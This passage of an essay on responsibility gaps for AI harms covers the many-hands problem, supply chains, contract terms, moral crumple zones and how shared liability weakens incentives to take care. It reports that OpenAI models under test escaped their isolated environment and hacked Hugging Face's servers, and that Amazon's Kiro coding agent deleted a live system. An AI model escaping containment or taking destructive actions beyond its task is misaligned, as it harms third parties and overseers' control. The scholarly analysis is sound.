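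| Active responsibility | People who see a duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to act on it | The firm's engineers think only about making triage faster |

Machine learning is only one cause of these gaps. As an example of a gap in public accountability, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of private contractors who could not or would not explain errors in systems that some US states used to allocate welfare benefits. Ordinary software protected by trade secrecy can cause this kind of gap. Active responsibility can fail because a manager sincerely believes that a product's harms are somebody else's concern, or because staff know their duty but lack the training or courage to resist pressure from their superiors.

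They also deny that learning machines created the culpability gap, since bureaucracies and companies already had it. Their example is a car crash in which the driver relies on an automated system from the car's manufacturer, with software from a second company, machine learning from a third and data from other drivers. Public agencies set the standards, regulate the traffic and license the drivers. This would be a problem of many hands even if every component were predictable. Learning makes it worse because more of these people can honestly say they could not have foreseen what happened.

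### Whether the gap reduces to many hands

The philosopher Joan Llorca Albareda goes further and denies that AI has a separate responsibility gap at all. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that it reduces to one of two older problems, depending on what sort of agent an AI system is. Llorca Albareda's 2024 outline of the argument considers three views:

- An AI system is a moral agent and can bear responsibility. We should then understand it as we understand a responsible collective, such as a company on Peter French's account.
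- It is a moral agent but cannot bear responsibility.
- It is neither a moral agent nor responsible.

On the last two views, only the people who built, supplied and used the system could be responsible, so the gap is a problem of many hands. The legal scholar Daria Kim reaches a similar diagnosis for the law of civil wrongs in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency* (2023). Kim argues that the main difficulty is that causation between human conduct and harm is highly distributed, and that describing AI systems as autonomous misleads people about this.

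A case involving few people is a good test of the reduction. Suppose one programmer builds a triage agent and sells it to one doctor. The agent learns from the doctor's corrections, and after a month it starts leaving old diagnoses out of its summaries. A patient is then harmed.

Perhaps the programmer knew that the agent drops information its user seldom looks at, and the doctor knew that old diagnoses affect doses. They could have foreseen the harm only by talking to each other. In this case, the responsibility gap does reduce to a problem of many hands, though only two people are involved.

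But suppose the two of them could not have foreseen the omission even by pooling their knowledge. Then, on van de Poel's definition, there is no problem of many hands, because there was nothing they could reasonably have done as a group. If the agent is only a tool, there is no responsible collective either. This is the case Matthias had in mind, and the reduction does not cover it. Llorca Albareda could reply that nobody really builds such a system alone, since people are also responsible for the large databases and the criteria used in training. But these additional contributors are not to blame if they could not have foreseen the harm either. And if the programmer used the agent himself, the case would involve only one person. The reduction is plausible for most commercial systems, but not as a general claim.

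An incident in July 2026 came close to the one-developer case. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several of its models with reduced safeguards. While trying to do well on the test, the models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had trained the models, run the test and set the goal. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil observed that the case lacked the usual practical obstacles to a lawsuit, because the company had identified itself, had documented its decision to weaken the safeguards and could pay. The main obstacle was proving fault, since there is no settled view of what reasonable care in testing and containing such a model requires. Many people at OpenAI presumably contributed, but the difficulty did not come from a long supply chain.

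### The choice to release an unpredictable machine

The sceptics' main reply is now that even if a maker cannot predict what a machine will do, it knows that the machine is unpredictable and decides whether to release it. Matthias set this point aside in his footnote about selling lifts. Thompson's standard for negligence supports the reply, because it requires only that someone should have expected mistakes of that general kind.

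In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich made a related objection to ruling out the commanding officer as the responsible party. Ruling the officer out assumes that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm. Himmelreich rejected this assumption and argued that people can be responsible because they are in command, even though others carry out the task. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), Daniel Tigard argued that our practices of holding people responsible are more varied than Matthias allowed. We ask people to explain themselves and to do better next time, and a developer can do both without having controlled the machine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Peter Königs challenged those who believe in responsibility gaps to say exactly when the gaps occur and why they would be bad.

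A defender of Matthias can answer that responsibility for taking a risk is different from responsibility for the harm that follows. Two firms might release the same agent with the same care, and only one firm's agent might harm a patient. But when the risk was unreasonable, we usually blame people for both the risk and the harm. A drunk driver cannot predict whom he will hit, yet we blame him for the death as well as for driving drunk. An unpredictable harm can therefore be somebody's fault, and a responsibility gap could remain only where releasing the machine was reasonable.

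Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that nobody is to blame in such cases, and they do not find this troubling. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took proper precautions, and society tolerates this. In their view, AI should meet the same test, failing as rarely as is technically feasible and posing as little risk as possible to each person exposed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this comes close to assuming the answer, because engineers know roughly what proper precautions for a bridge are, while people still disagree about what they are for AI.

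Much therefore depends on whether one describes the harm broadly, as the omission of an important fact, or narrowly, as the omission of this patient's kidney disease. Abungu (2026) treats this choice as central to negligence law for autonomous agents and proposes that courts use broad categories when deciding whether a party owed a duty of care. Past incidents also make it harder to claim that a harm was unforeseeable. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the law professor Ryan Calo said in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* that proving such incidents foreseeable should not be so hard now that they have begun to happen. A company involved in a later incident probably could not plead novelty, even if OpenAI might have been able to.

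Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that there are no responsibility gaps. Either a harm is blameless and no blame is missing, or blame is appropriate and falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers, regulators or others who contributed.

The dilemma is persuasive when there is a single maker, such as the programmer who both built and used the agent, but weaker when there are several contributors. With the fire brigade's suits, each person may have acted reasonably given what they knew, even though we could have expected the group to arrange a test. Blame then seems appropriate, but no individual is a fitting target. The sceptics therefore have a good answer to the gap that Matthias described, but it does not resolve the problem of many hands.

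### Lost control and welcome gaps

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think the real danger is a control gap, which exists when a machine exposes people to more risk than is morally acceptable. *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) describes it as a mismatch between the causal control an agent has and the moral control it ought to have or imitate. The triage agent, for instance, controls what goes into a dosing query, but it does not reliably include the facts that make a dose dangerous. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suggest four ways to close such gaps: making artificial agents into moral agents, giving humans meaningful control, safety engineering, and social control. They apply the same analysis to collective agents such as companies.

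This has a practical advantage, because a hospital can measure how often dosing queries omit a serious illness without deciding who would be to blame. But someone has to measure it and act on the result. If no party considers this its job, the control gap persists because of what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call a gap in active responsibility.

People often accept some loss of control deliberately. Van de Poel and Sand's *Responsibility beyond Control* discusses Ezio Di Nucci's observation that people adopt autonomous technologies to gain control. A hospital may buy a triage agent to manage its queue better but give up some control over the agent's messages to the pharmacy.

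In 2016 John Danaher warned that when a machine causes harm and nobody deserves punishment, people may look for a scapegoat. But in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he argued that some gaps are welcome. A choice is tragic when every option involves a serious moral loss, as when two patients need the last intensive-care bed. Whoever decides may carry guilt and blame for years, even though no option was right. Letting a machine decide can spare people that burden.

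His argument covers only some cases. Ranking two equally urgent patients may be a tragic choice, but leaving the kidney disease out of a query is a mistake, and sparing people responsibility for it has no comparable benefit. The same agent can do both, so a hospital that welcomed the gap for the ranking would still need someone to be responsible for the queries. Designers might also describe avoidable mistakes as hard choices.

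### Five layers of human choice

In a *PNAS* Perspective, Hilbert offers a way to find the responsible people without settling whether machines are agents. He argues that every machine-learning system starts with a human who specifies what it should optimise, and that people make further choices at every later stage. He sorts these choices into five layers, shown here with the parties who would make them in the hospital.

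| Layer | What people choose | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | What the system optimises | The laboratory and its investors |
| 1. Training | Data, architecture and feedback | The laboratory |
| 2. Deployment | Instructions, safeguards and intended users | The software firm and the hospital |
| 3. Use | Particular requests | Hospital staff |
| 4. Duty of care | Monitoring and correcting the system in use | The hospital and the nurse |

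At each layer, Hilbert asks three questions. Can we attribute the relevant intention to this party? Did its choices cause the harm, and was the harm foreseeable? What share of the responsibility does it bear? The more specific a party's intention about the output, the greater its responsibility. If the intention was general, the party's responsibility depends on what it knew or should have known.

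Hilbert compares a language model to a die. Someone who makes a die that always lands on six intends a six, while someone who makes a fair die intends no particular result but still chooses the distribution. If five identical rolls in a row would cause damage, the maker can work out how likely that is and warn the user, who then takes on much of the responsibility for continuing to roll. Randomness therefore moves responsibility from the particular result to the design. This contradicts Matthias's view that statistics cannot help, and Hilbert seems right, since we routinely hold people responsible for risks. The comparison is inexact, though, because a language model's makers know the probabilities only roughly and may not know about some kinds of failure.

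Hilbert holds that in current systems this chain of human intention weakens but never breaks. When one model supplies the feedback that trains another, somebody still chose that arrangement. The chain would break only if a system replaced its objective with goals that did not derive from any human input, and he says no existing system can do this.

An unbroken chain proves less than Hilbert sometimes suggests, however. Matthias never denied that people choose to build learning machines. He denied that they know enough about the consequences. Hilbert's own comparison with parents shows the difference. Parents who let a 15-year-old practise driving in their car are responsible if he crashes, but they are not responsible for everything he does at forty, although their choices shaped him. Foreseeability decides the matter, so the second of Hilbert's questions does most of the work. He also concedes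 that four problems remain open: how to divide responsibility among the several suppliers of one system, how to prove fault inside a model that nobody can interpret, how to deal with harms that appear only after deployment, and how to provide remedies quickly enough to keep up with the technology. The layers do at least identify whom to ask and about which decision. (Hilbert discloses that he has given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI.)

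### When the other party is also a machine

A network of agents is both unpredictable and the work of many contributors. Suppose both agents in the hospital case keep learning while in use. The pharmacy agent answers short queries faster, so the triage agent, which the software firm rewards for speed, learns to send shorter ones. The pharmacy agent learns to fill in missing details with typical values. Each company tests its own agent and finds nothing wrong, because the dangerous pattern appears only when the two work together.

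Matthias's argument is stronger here than it was for the lift. He said that as programmers lose influence over a learning machine, its operating environment gains influence over it. In this case, each agent's environment is largely the other agent, which is changing too. If Sparrow's conclusion extends beyond war, we should not use such networks for decisions for which somebody must be responsible.

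For Llorca Albareda, this is a problem of many hands unless the network is a responsible collective. On French's account, two agents that only exchange queries hardly qualify as a responsible collective. As with the programmer and the doctor, whether this is a problem of many hands depends on what the companies could have found out together. A joint test might well have revealed the shortened queries.

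The sceptics' reply is harder to apply, because each company may have acted reasonably in releasing an agent that was safe on its own. Somebody should answer instead for the choice to connect the agents, which the hospital made in this version. If the triage agent had found the pharmacy agent in an online directory, no human would have chosen that connection, but somebody would have chosen to let the agent decide which agents to connect to. How much blame that person deserves depends on what was already known about agents that do this.

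On the control-gap view, the parties should measure the risk that the two agents pose together, because testing each agent alone misses the fault. This may require access that no single party has. Danaher's argument is no reason to welcome the gap, because failing to measure this risk does not involve a tragic choice.

For Hilbert, adding a second agent makes the chain longer but does not break it. Each agent has its own set of layers, and the triage agent writes the request that the pharmacy agent receives. No human chose the words of that request, so we have to trace it back to the people who designed, deployed and used the triage agent. Their intentions were very general, and on Hilbert's scale general intentions carry less responsibility unless the harm was foreseeable. Many parties could therefore each bear a small share of the responsibility.

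Following the chain may also be impractical. In Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes a person who gives a task to one agent, which divides it among thousands of others. He says that by the time they finish, no human can easily reconstruct who or what decided each step.

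## How companies and human operators divide control, information and blame

Whether a party to a harm has a good excuse depends largely on what it could have changed and what it could have known. Companies in a supply chain settle much of this in advance, when they divide the software into parts and sign contracts. The table gives a plausible division for the hospital case.

| Party | What it can change | What it can see | What it can say was someone else's job |
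|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | How the model condenses long documents | Its own tests | Making the product safe for patients |
| Software firm | The agent's instructions and the contents of a dosing query | Its own instructions and logs | Checking each order before approval |
| Pharmacy company | Which facts its agent requires before giving a dose | The queries it receives | Sending the relevant medical history |
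| Hospital | Staffing, workload and whether to use the agents | Patient records and what happens to patients | Testing the software |
| Nurse | Whether to approve, reject or look further | The draft, and the full record if he has time | Calculating the dose and setting the workload |

Two of these parties could have prevented the bleed with little effort. The pharmacy company could have had its agent refuse to give a dose without a kidney test, and the firm could have had its agent send the result of one with every query. Only the hospital both held the woman's records and knew what happened to her, but it could not change either agent. Each party could also believe somebody else was making the check it left out.

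### How far each company can see

A company generally knows the organisations it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones they deal with, but little beyond that. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, call this limit the accountability horizon. A company can also know who supplies a component without knowing how it works. An AI laboratory's customers usually cannot inspect its model or how it was trained, and the laboratory does not know everything they use the model for.

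System prompts are the standing instructions that an organisation gives a language model before any user's request. Each organisation in a chain can add its own, but *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each sees only the prompts it wrote. This can cause harm even when every instruction is sensible. Suppose the laboratory tells the model to keep summaries short, and the firm tells it to list only conditions related to the patient's complaint. Nobody has read both instructions, and together they make it likely that a summary for a woman with chest pain will omit her kidney problems.

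Assessing a system's risks requires knowing how it was made and where people use it. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that often no party knows enough about both, and doubt that rules based on risk assessment suit such supply chains. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests that suppliers withhold information mainly for commercial reasons. It adds that a supplier may not realise it has created a risk, and that some risks appear only when several companies' components work together.

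Separate tests can miss such risks even if neither agent keeps learning in use. Suppose the triage agent includes every important illness in 99 per cent of its summaries, and the pharmacy agent gives the right dose for 99 per cent of complete queries. Together, these figures suggest that about 98 per cent of doses will be right, but the rate could be much lower for patients with long records. The triage agent's omissions may be concentrated among these patients, who are also the most likely to need an adjusted dose, and neither company could detect this from its own figure.

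The chain can also change from one patient to the next. The triage agent contacts the pharmacy agent only when it drafts a drug order, and it might contact a different service for a scan. Cobbe and colleagues note that the full set of participants may become clear only after the system has produced its result.

The paper is a conceptual analysis and does not measure how often companies lack the information they need. The accountability horizon explains only part of the hospital case, namely why the laboratory, which had no dealings with the pharmacy company, knew nothing about the dosing query. It does not cover the firm and the pharmacy company, because their agents exchanged messages directly.

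In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to record which organisations supply AI to which others. They started with 36 large model providers, searched the web month by month for documents about them, and used a language model to extract the relationships described. More than 13,000 documents, dated from November 2022 to October 2026, yielded about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after they removed those that rarely appeared. The map is most complete around the large providers and leaves out private deals. It might show which laboratory supplied the software firm, but it would probably miss the link between the two agents in the hospital. Even a complete map would show only that two companies have a relationship, not how well each understands the other's product.

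An AI supply chain with many links may still depend on only a few companies. Cobbe and colleagues describe one in which a single cloud provider appears at three points, for instance by hosting both an AI service and the application that uses it. In 2023, they thought these supply chains were consolidating around Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Such a provider depends little on any one customer, but the customer may be unable to operate without the provider, which leaves the customer in a weak position to demand information or changes.

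Cobbe and colleagues suggest tracking the flow of data between companies and requiring providers to find out who their customers are and what those customers intend to do. They concede that checks on customers reveal only one or two steps of the chain, but one step would have been enough for the hospital's dosing query.

### What engineers regard as their job

People may also fail to look for available information because they do not think it concerns them. In Widder and Nafus's *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022), 27 people who build AI systems described in interviews which possible harms they felt able and obliged to address. The participants, who lived in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa, included employees of eight companies, from small start-ups to multinationals, as well as four university researchers and seven contributors to open-source projects.

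Participants in Widder and Nafus's study generally acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they almost always placed responsibility for dealing with it outside their own team. Widder and Nafus connect this to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that people can use without knowing how they work inside. Modularity makes large systems possible because a programmer can work on one part without understanding the rest. It also encourages programmers to think they don't need to understand the people the system affects.

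Where people worked in the chain affected how they described their responsibility. Those who made general-purpose tools saw endless uses for them and felt no more responsible for the harms than anyone else. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making machinery whose customer goes on to produce gun barrels: "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun." An engineer who assembled a translation demonstration from existing components did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework, because others had built it. He also did not think it was his job to correct biased translations, because the client who eventually deployed the service would have the final responsibility.

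Engineers closer to the users could see more of the possible harms, but some were glad not to be closer still. The technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality software for defence clients said programme managers acted as a buffer between his engineers and the users. He thought he should not be involved in conversations with customers.

Some participants lacked the knowledge to do more. A student building software to detect cancer did not know what the X-ray machine looked like or how differences in its light affected his images. Better documentation would not have helped him much, because he would have struggled to interpret it. In the hospital case, an engineer at the software firm might read that the model sometimes drops old diagnoses but not know that one of those diagnoses could change the dose of a blood thinner.

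Companies could also assign ethical work in ways that left out the people who knew most. A researcher who regularly talked to customers thought he might have useful answers to his company's ethics assessment, but filling it in was the engineers' job. Another participant said nobody had given him time to think about responsible AI, so he did not regard it as part of his work.

But some of the people interviewed did act. One woman watched videos of garment workers whom a prospective client wanted to track, and saw that they worked from six in the morning until nine at night. Her team gave the project a low priority until the client withdrew. A team building a body scanner tried it on themselves and discussed how it might hurt users. Other participants worried about their reputation or about what to tell friends who asked what they did. Nearly half mentioned privacy laws or similar rules, which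 gave them a recognised way to raise some harms at work.

Widder and Nafus recruited partly through personal contacts and referrals, so their study can show how these engineers reasoned but not how common such reasoning is. All but one participant identified as men. The study also had no comparison group of engineers who built complete systems within one company, so it cannot establish that modularity caused the attitudes. Profit and deadlines might produce the same attitudes anywhere. An older study, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), likewise found that developers left the main responsibility to the user, however responsible they were otherwise. It also found that the possibility of physical harm gave developers a personal motive to act responsibly, so engineers who build medical products may feel more responsible than those who build translation demonstrations.

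A newer study with a much larger sample, *"What Should I Do?" Guidelines for Responsibly Integrating AI in Software Engineering* (2026), drew on 1,118 developers at Microsoft, GitHub and the drug company Pfizer. The developers described delegating work to AI when they could verify the results, while keeping judgement and accountability for themselves. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier evidence, because the study concerns how developers use AI to do their own work. An engineer at the software firm could take full responsibility for every line of code that an AI tool helped her write and still believe that checking doses was the hospital's job. Of the developers who assessed the resulting guidelines, 89 per cent wanted to adopt them, though that is weaker evidence than following them under a deadline.

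Widder's own summary, *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability* (2023), lists three ways forward. Companies could state more clearly who does which ethical task, or they could strengthen contact between people who each have partial knowledge. A more radical option is to solve problems without modular supply chains. For the hospital, the first option might mean assigning the testing of dosing queries to the software firm, and the second might mean bringing the firm's engineers together with the pharmacists. The two are compatible, but the meeting would probably have to come first so that people could identify the tasks to assign.

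### How contracts move responsibility downstream

Companies can also assign responsibilities by contract, but the stronger party usually drafts it. Nissenbaum complained of ownership without liability, and Cobbe and colleagues think that online services have since given providers more control but no more liability. A vendor that sold a program on a disk had little control over it afterwards, whereas a provider that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it at any time. The provider's standard contract typically reserves that right and disclaims liability for what customers do with the model.

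In 2026 Meta gave notice of new Commercial Terms for businesses that use its products, including those that only run advertisements or a WhatsApp Business account. According to National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms*, they were due to take effect on 30 October and made customers entirely responsible for AI errors. A business could not negotiate, and one that disagreed had to stop using Meta's products commercially. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent*, published by the law firm Dickinson Wright in November 2026, describes a large provider, apparently Meta, whose updated terms made the business customer "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The article also notes that US senators had meanwhile proposed making both the builders and the business users of agents liable for some of the harm agents do.

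Customers may also have to pay Meta's costs. Under30CEO's *AI Liability* describes a duty to compensate Meta for claims about its business agents, including legal fees, though the article relies on other press reports and not on the contract itself. If its description is correct, a small shop whose agent misleads a buyer might have to pay both the buyer and Meta's legal fees.

Other providers' terms assign responsibility less sweepingly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, holds consumers responsible for what they submit and for all "Actions", including those they direct Claude to take. Anthropic's *k12 terms* require schools that use Claude to accept responsibility for all activity under their accounts and to warn users to check factual claims independently. A company that obtains Claude through another firm's online marketplace has two suppliers, and under Anthropic's *service specific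 terms*, Anthropic is not responsible for the marketplace.

Some terms transfer a task along with the risk. *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), by the law firm Marks & Clerk, explained that Anthropic's usage policy required human oversight of high-impact decisions about people from 12 November 2026. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* reported that, for uses in health care, the policy calls for a human with the authority to review Claude's recommendations and change them. If the hospital's laboratory had such a policy, the nurse's approval would be a condition of using the model. This might protect patients, since he could catch a bad order, but it would also give the laboratory a defence whenever he missed one, even if he had no time to check it.

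Contract terms can change quickly when customers object. OpenAI published terms for its ChatGPT Business Hub on 10 November 2026, and lawyers feared that the terms would make businesses give up claims unrelated to the service, including claims about content on their websites. According to Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns*, OpenAI revised the terms on 18 November, hours after a reporter asked about them. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had not intended the earlier wording to cover such cases, but one lawyer called that wording "incredibly intentional". Under the revised terms, businesses still give up claims arising from their own agents.

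There is a reasonable case for making the customer responsible. The hospital knows its patients and decides what to entrust to an agent, while the laboratory may have thousands of customers whose work it cannot see. Naming one responsible party also keeps the parties from blaming each other. But the hospital would then have to answer for faults that it can neither detect nor repair. Cobbe and colleagues objected similarly to a draft of the European Union's AI Act, which could have made a customer responsible for how somebody else had trained a model. They feared that such customers would simply claim to comply.

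Contracts can divide responsibility between the parties. Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) recommends that businesses define what the AI is for, promise only what it can realistically do and state what human review it needs. For example, a clause requiring the pharmacy agent to reject incomplete queries would tie responsibility to something the pharmacy company controls.

The companies also cannot settle by contract what they owe to someone who never signed it. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed Jake Moffatt about bereavement fares, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and held the airline liable. The woman in the hospital could likewise sue whichever company the law allows. The contracts would then determine which company ultimately paid, but not who was morally responsible, because signing a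 contract does not give anyone knowledge or control that they lack.

### The moral crumple zone

The last person in the chain often has the least say over these arrangements. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, protecting the technology and the companies behind it.

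Requiring human approval can create this position. Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that companies often use such approvals to shield themselves from liability. They say that for real oversight, a reviewer needs an explanation of what the agent proposes and which data it used, enough time to evaluate the proposal, and a power to refuse that the agent cannot bypass. The nurse has only the power to refuse, because the draft order does not show what the query left out and he has a dozen others to read.

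Medsker and Virmani add that the operator's everyday corrections can make the system look better than it is. If the nurse fixes ten bad drafts a week without reporting them, the agent looks reliable to the hospital. He gets little credit for this work and may get the blame for a bad draft he misses.

Medsker and Virmani's main example is an outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. An engineer used Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to fix a defect in a service that shows customers their costs. Kiro deleted the live system and started to rebuild it, and the service was down for 13 hours for customers in mainland China. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error", because the engineer had broader permissions than he should have had. Medsker and Virmani reply that Amazon blamed the engineer for something no human could have prevented, and that its rule requiring two people to approve such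 changes did not extend to agents.

Both accounts are incomplete. Nobody could have stopped Kiro once it had begun, but narrower permissions or a required second approval would have prevented the outage. Calling it user error attributes the mistake to one engineer, although Amazon decided which permissions its staff could have and which changes needed a second person. The public statement does not show that the engineer suffered any penalty.

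### The crash in Tempe

Investigators and prosecutors reached quite different conclusions about who was at fault for the death of Elaine Herzberg. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car struck her as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

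The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but does not prosecute, reported in November 2019 that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change it disregarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path properly. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Once the software identified an emergency, it waited one second before responding, a delay Uber had built in to prevent needless braking. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

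The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by a television show she was streaming on her phone. It also faulted Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of its safety drivers, and doing too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one, and it seldom reviewed the recordings it had of its drivers. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

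The legal consequences were less evenly spread. Uber reached a settlement with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks, and in March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez, who was in the car, was the only person to face criminal charges. A grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

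The crash only partly fits the definition of a moral crumple zone, though many people cite it as one. Vasquez could have braked if she had been watching, as her job required, and the NTSB did not treat her as a scapegoat. But she did not control the design of the software, the removal of the second crew member or the lack of supervision, all of which made one person's inattention more dangerous. The nurse is a clearer case, because reading the draft carefully would not have revealed the kidney disease, whereas an attentive driver would probably have seen Herzberg in time.

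Thompson's criteria fit the crash fairly well because they allow several people to be responsible to different degrees. Vasquez was negligent, and so were any managers who should have known that people left alone to watch a machine for hours will stop watching. Managers' negligence is often hard to prosecute because it is harder to show which manager's decision caused a death than to show what one driver did in a particular minute.

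### Approvals that outrun checking

AI agents can weaken human oversight even when the human makes no mistake, because an organisation may ask a person to approve more decisions than anyone could understand. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes this in software teams where agents write code and a human must approve each change.

They distinguish authority from capacity. A person has authority over a decision if the organisation recognises their right to make it. A person has capacity if they can work out, in the time available, what the decision is based on and how it might go wrong. A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision has been carried out and nobody had both authority and capacity.

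Romanchuk and Bondar compare the number of decisions that need approval in a given time with the number a person can properly check. While the number of decisions stays within that limit, the approver can understand each one. When it far exceeds the limit, the approver still signs but relies on quick signals, such as a green tick from an automated test. The system logs the same approval in both cases, so the records don't show how much the approver understood.

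They present no measurements, so these numbers are only an illustration. Suppose the nurse needs six minutes to check a draft against the full record. He can check ten an hour, so H is 10. If he receives eight drafts an hour, he can check them all. If the hospital connects more agents and he receives 60 an hour, dividing his time evenly gives him one minute for each, which is too little to check any of them properly. If he instead checks ten and approves the rest, he signs 50 orders an hour without understanding them.

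Suppose also that one draft in a hundred contains a dangerous mistake. In an eight-hour shift he receives 480 drafts, of which about 4.8 are dangerous. By checking one in six at random, he catches 0.8 of these on average and approves the other four. A second nurse would double H to 20, but it would take six nurses to check everything, and another set of agents could produce more drafts than even six could check.

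Romanchuk and Bondar claim that beyond some ratio of G to H, checking stops working altogether. The example supports this only if the nurse divides his time evenly among the drafts. If he instead checks some drafts in full, the proportion he understands falls gradually as G rises. He could do better by choosing the orders most likely to cause serious harm, such as those for blood thinners.

They also argue that adding automated tests makes the vacuum worse. Each test gives the approver another reassuring signal but no more time, so people look at the work itself less often and eventually lose the habit. This is plausible, but a wider responsibility vacuum need not cause more harm. Suppose an automated rule stops 90 per cent of the dangerous drafts, and the nurse trusts it so completely that he checks nothing. About 0.5 dangerous orders then get through per shift, compared with four when he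 checked one in six. Patients are safer even though nobody understands the individual orders. The result would reverse if the rule caught few of the mistakes that matter, or if only a person reading the record would notice its errors.

Romanchuk and Bondar's argument also depends on organisational choices: each decision needs its own human approval, nobody is responsible for whole batches of decisions, and managers favour speed over careful checking. They restrict their claim to decisions that are irreversible or where a mistake would have serious consequences. They propose either redesigning what needs approval or making someone responsible for a batch or for the system as a whole.

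In the hospital, a senior pharmacist might check a random sample of the week's orders in full and have the power to suspend the agent. She could then reasonably answer for the rate of mistakes, because she could estimate it and had the authority to act, though she could not vouch for any order she had not read. The managers who set the number of drafts per nurse could already answer for that number, since they decide it and can work out how much time it leaves for each patient.

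## How splitting liability changes each party's incentive to take care

The more of a loss a company expects to bear, the stronger its incentive to prevent it. When several parties split a loss, each gains less by preventing it than a single party would if it bore the whole loss. Some legal rules, however, preserve the full incentive regardless of the number of parties.

### Why sharing a loss reduces care

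Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) gives the basic result for people who work together and divide what they produce. A worker who keeps only a quarter of what an extra hour produces will stop too early. The same reasoning applies to parties that divide a loss.

Suppose a party pays a share *s* of any harm. It will take more care until the next unit costs as much as it saves that party, which is only *s* times the harm avoided:

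marginal cost of care = *s* × marginal harm avoided

Society benefits from more care until the next unit costs as much as all the harm it prevents. The parties will take that much care only if each of them pays for the whole loss (*s* = 1). But if their payments add up to the loss, their shares add up to 1, so two or more parties cannot each pay for all of it.

For example, suppose the laboratory, the software firm, the pharmacy company and the hospital each choose a level of care x, which costs x²/2 in thousands of dollars. The expected harm is 500, minus 10 for every unit of care that any of them takes. The next unit of care costs about x and avoids 10 of harm, so the total cost is lowest when each party chooses x = 10. Care then costs 50 per party, the expected harm is 100, and the total cost is 300. If each party pays only a quarter of the harm, a unit of care saves it 2.5, so it chooses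 x = 2.5. The four parties then spend a total of 12.5 on care, but the expected harm rises to 400 and the total cost to 412.5.

A single company that did all four jobs and paid for all the harm would choose x = 10 for each job. Dividing the work among four companies therefore raises the expected harm from 100 to 400. If a fifth party brings its own way of reducing the harm and each party pays a fifth, each chooses x = 2. The expected harm stays at 400, and the total cost falls slightly, to 410. The fifth party does much less good than it could, but it does not make the system more dangerous. With other cost functions, adding a party could raise or lower the total amount of care.

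A cleverer formula for dividing the loss would not solve the problem. Border's *Moral hazard in teams* proves this for the original case of shared output, and the proof carries over to harm. When everyone takes the right amount of care, any party could save about a dollar by letting the expected harm rise by a dollar. To deter all four parties, each one's payment would have to rise by at least a dollar for each extra dollar of harm, or at least four dollars in total. But payments that only cover the loss would rise by one dollar in total.

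One solution is to charge each party for the whole harm, so that together they pay more than the victim lost. Kornhauser and Revesz (1998), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, describe a related rule, proposed by Miceli and Segerson, under which each party pays for the additional damage it causes. In the example, charging all four parties for the whole harm would collect 400 for a harm of 100. Somebody outside the group, such as the state, would have to keep the surplus, and the parties would have a strong reason to hide accidents. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, also points out that Holmström's scheme of this kind does not generally work for people who dislike risk.

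Another solution is for the same parties to deal with each other repeatedly. According to *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017), bonuses that the parties have a continuing interest in paying can then produce full effort. This might work between a hospital and its software supplier, but not between two agents that only ever exchange one query.

### Judging conduct instead of dividing the loss

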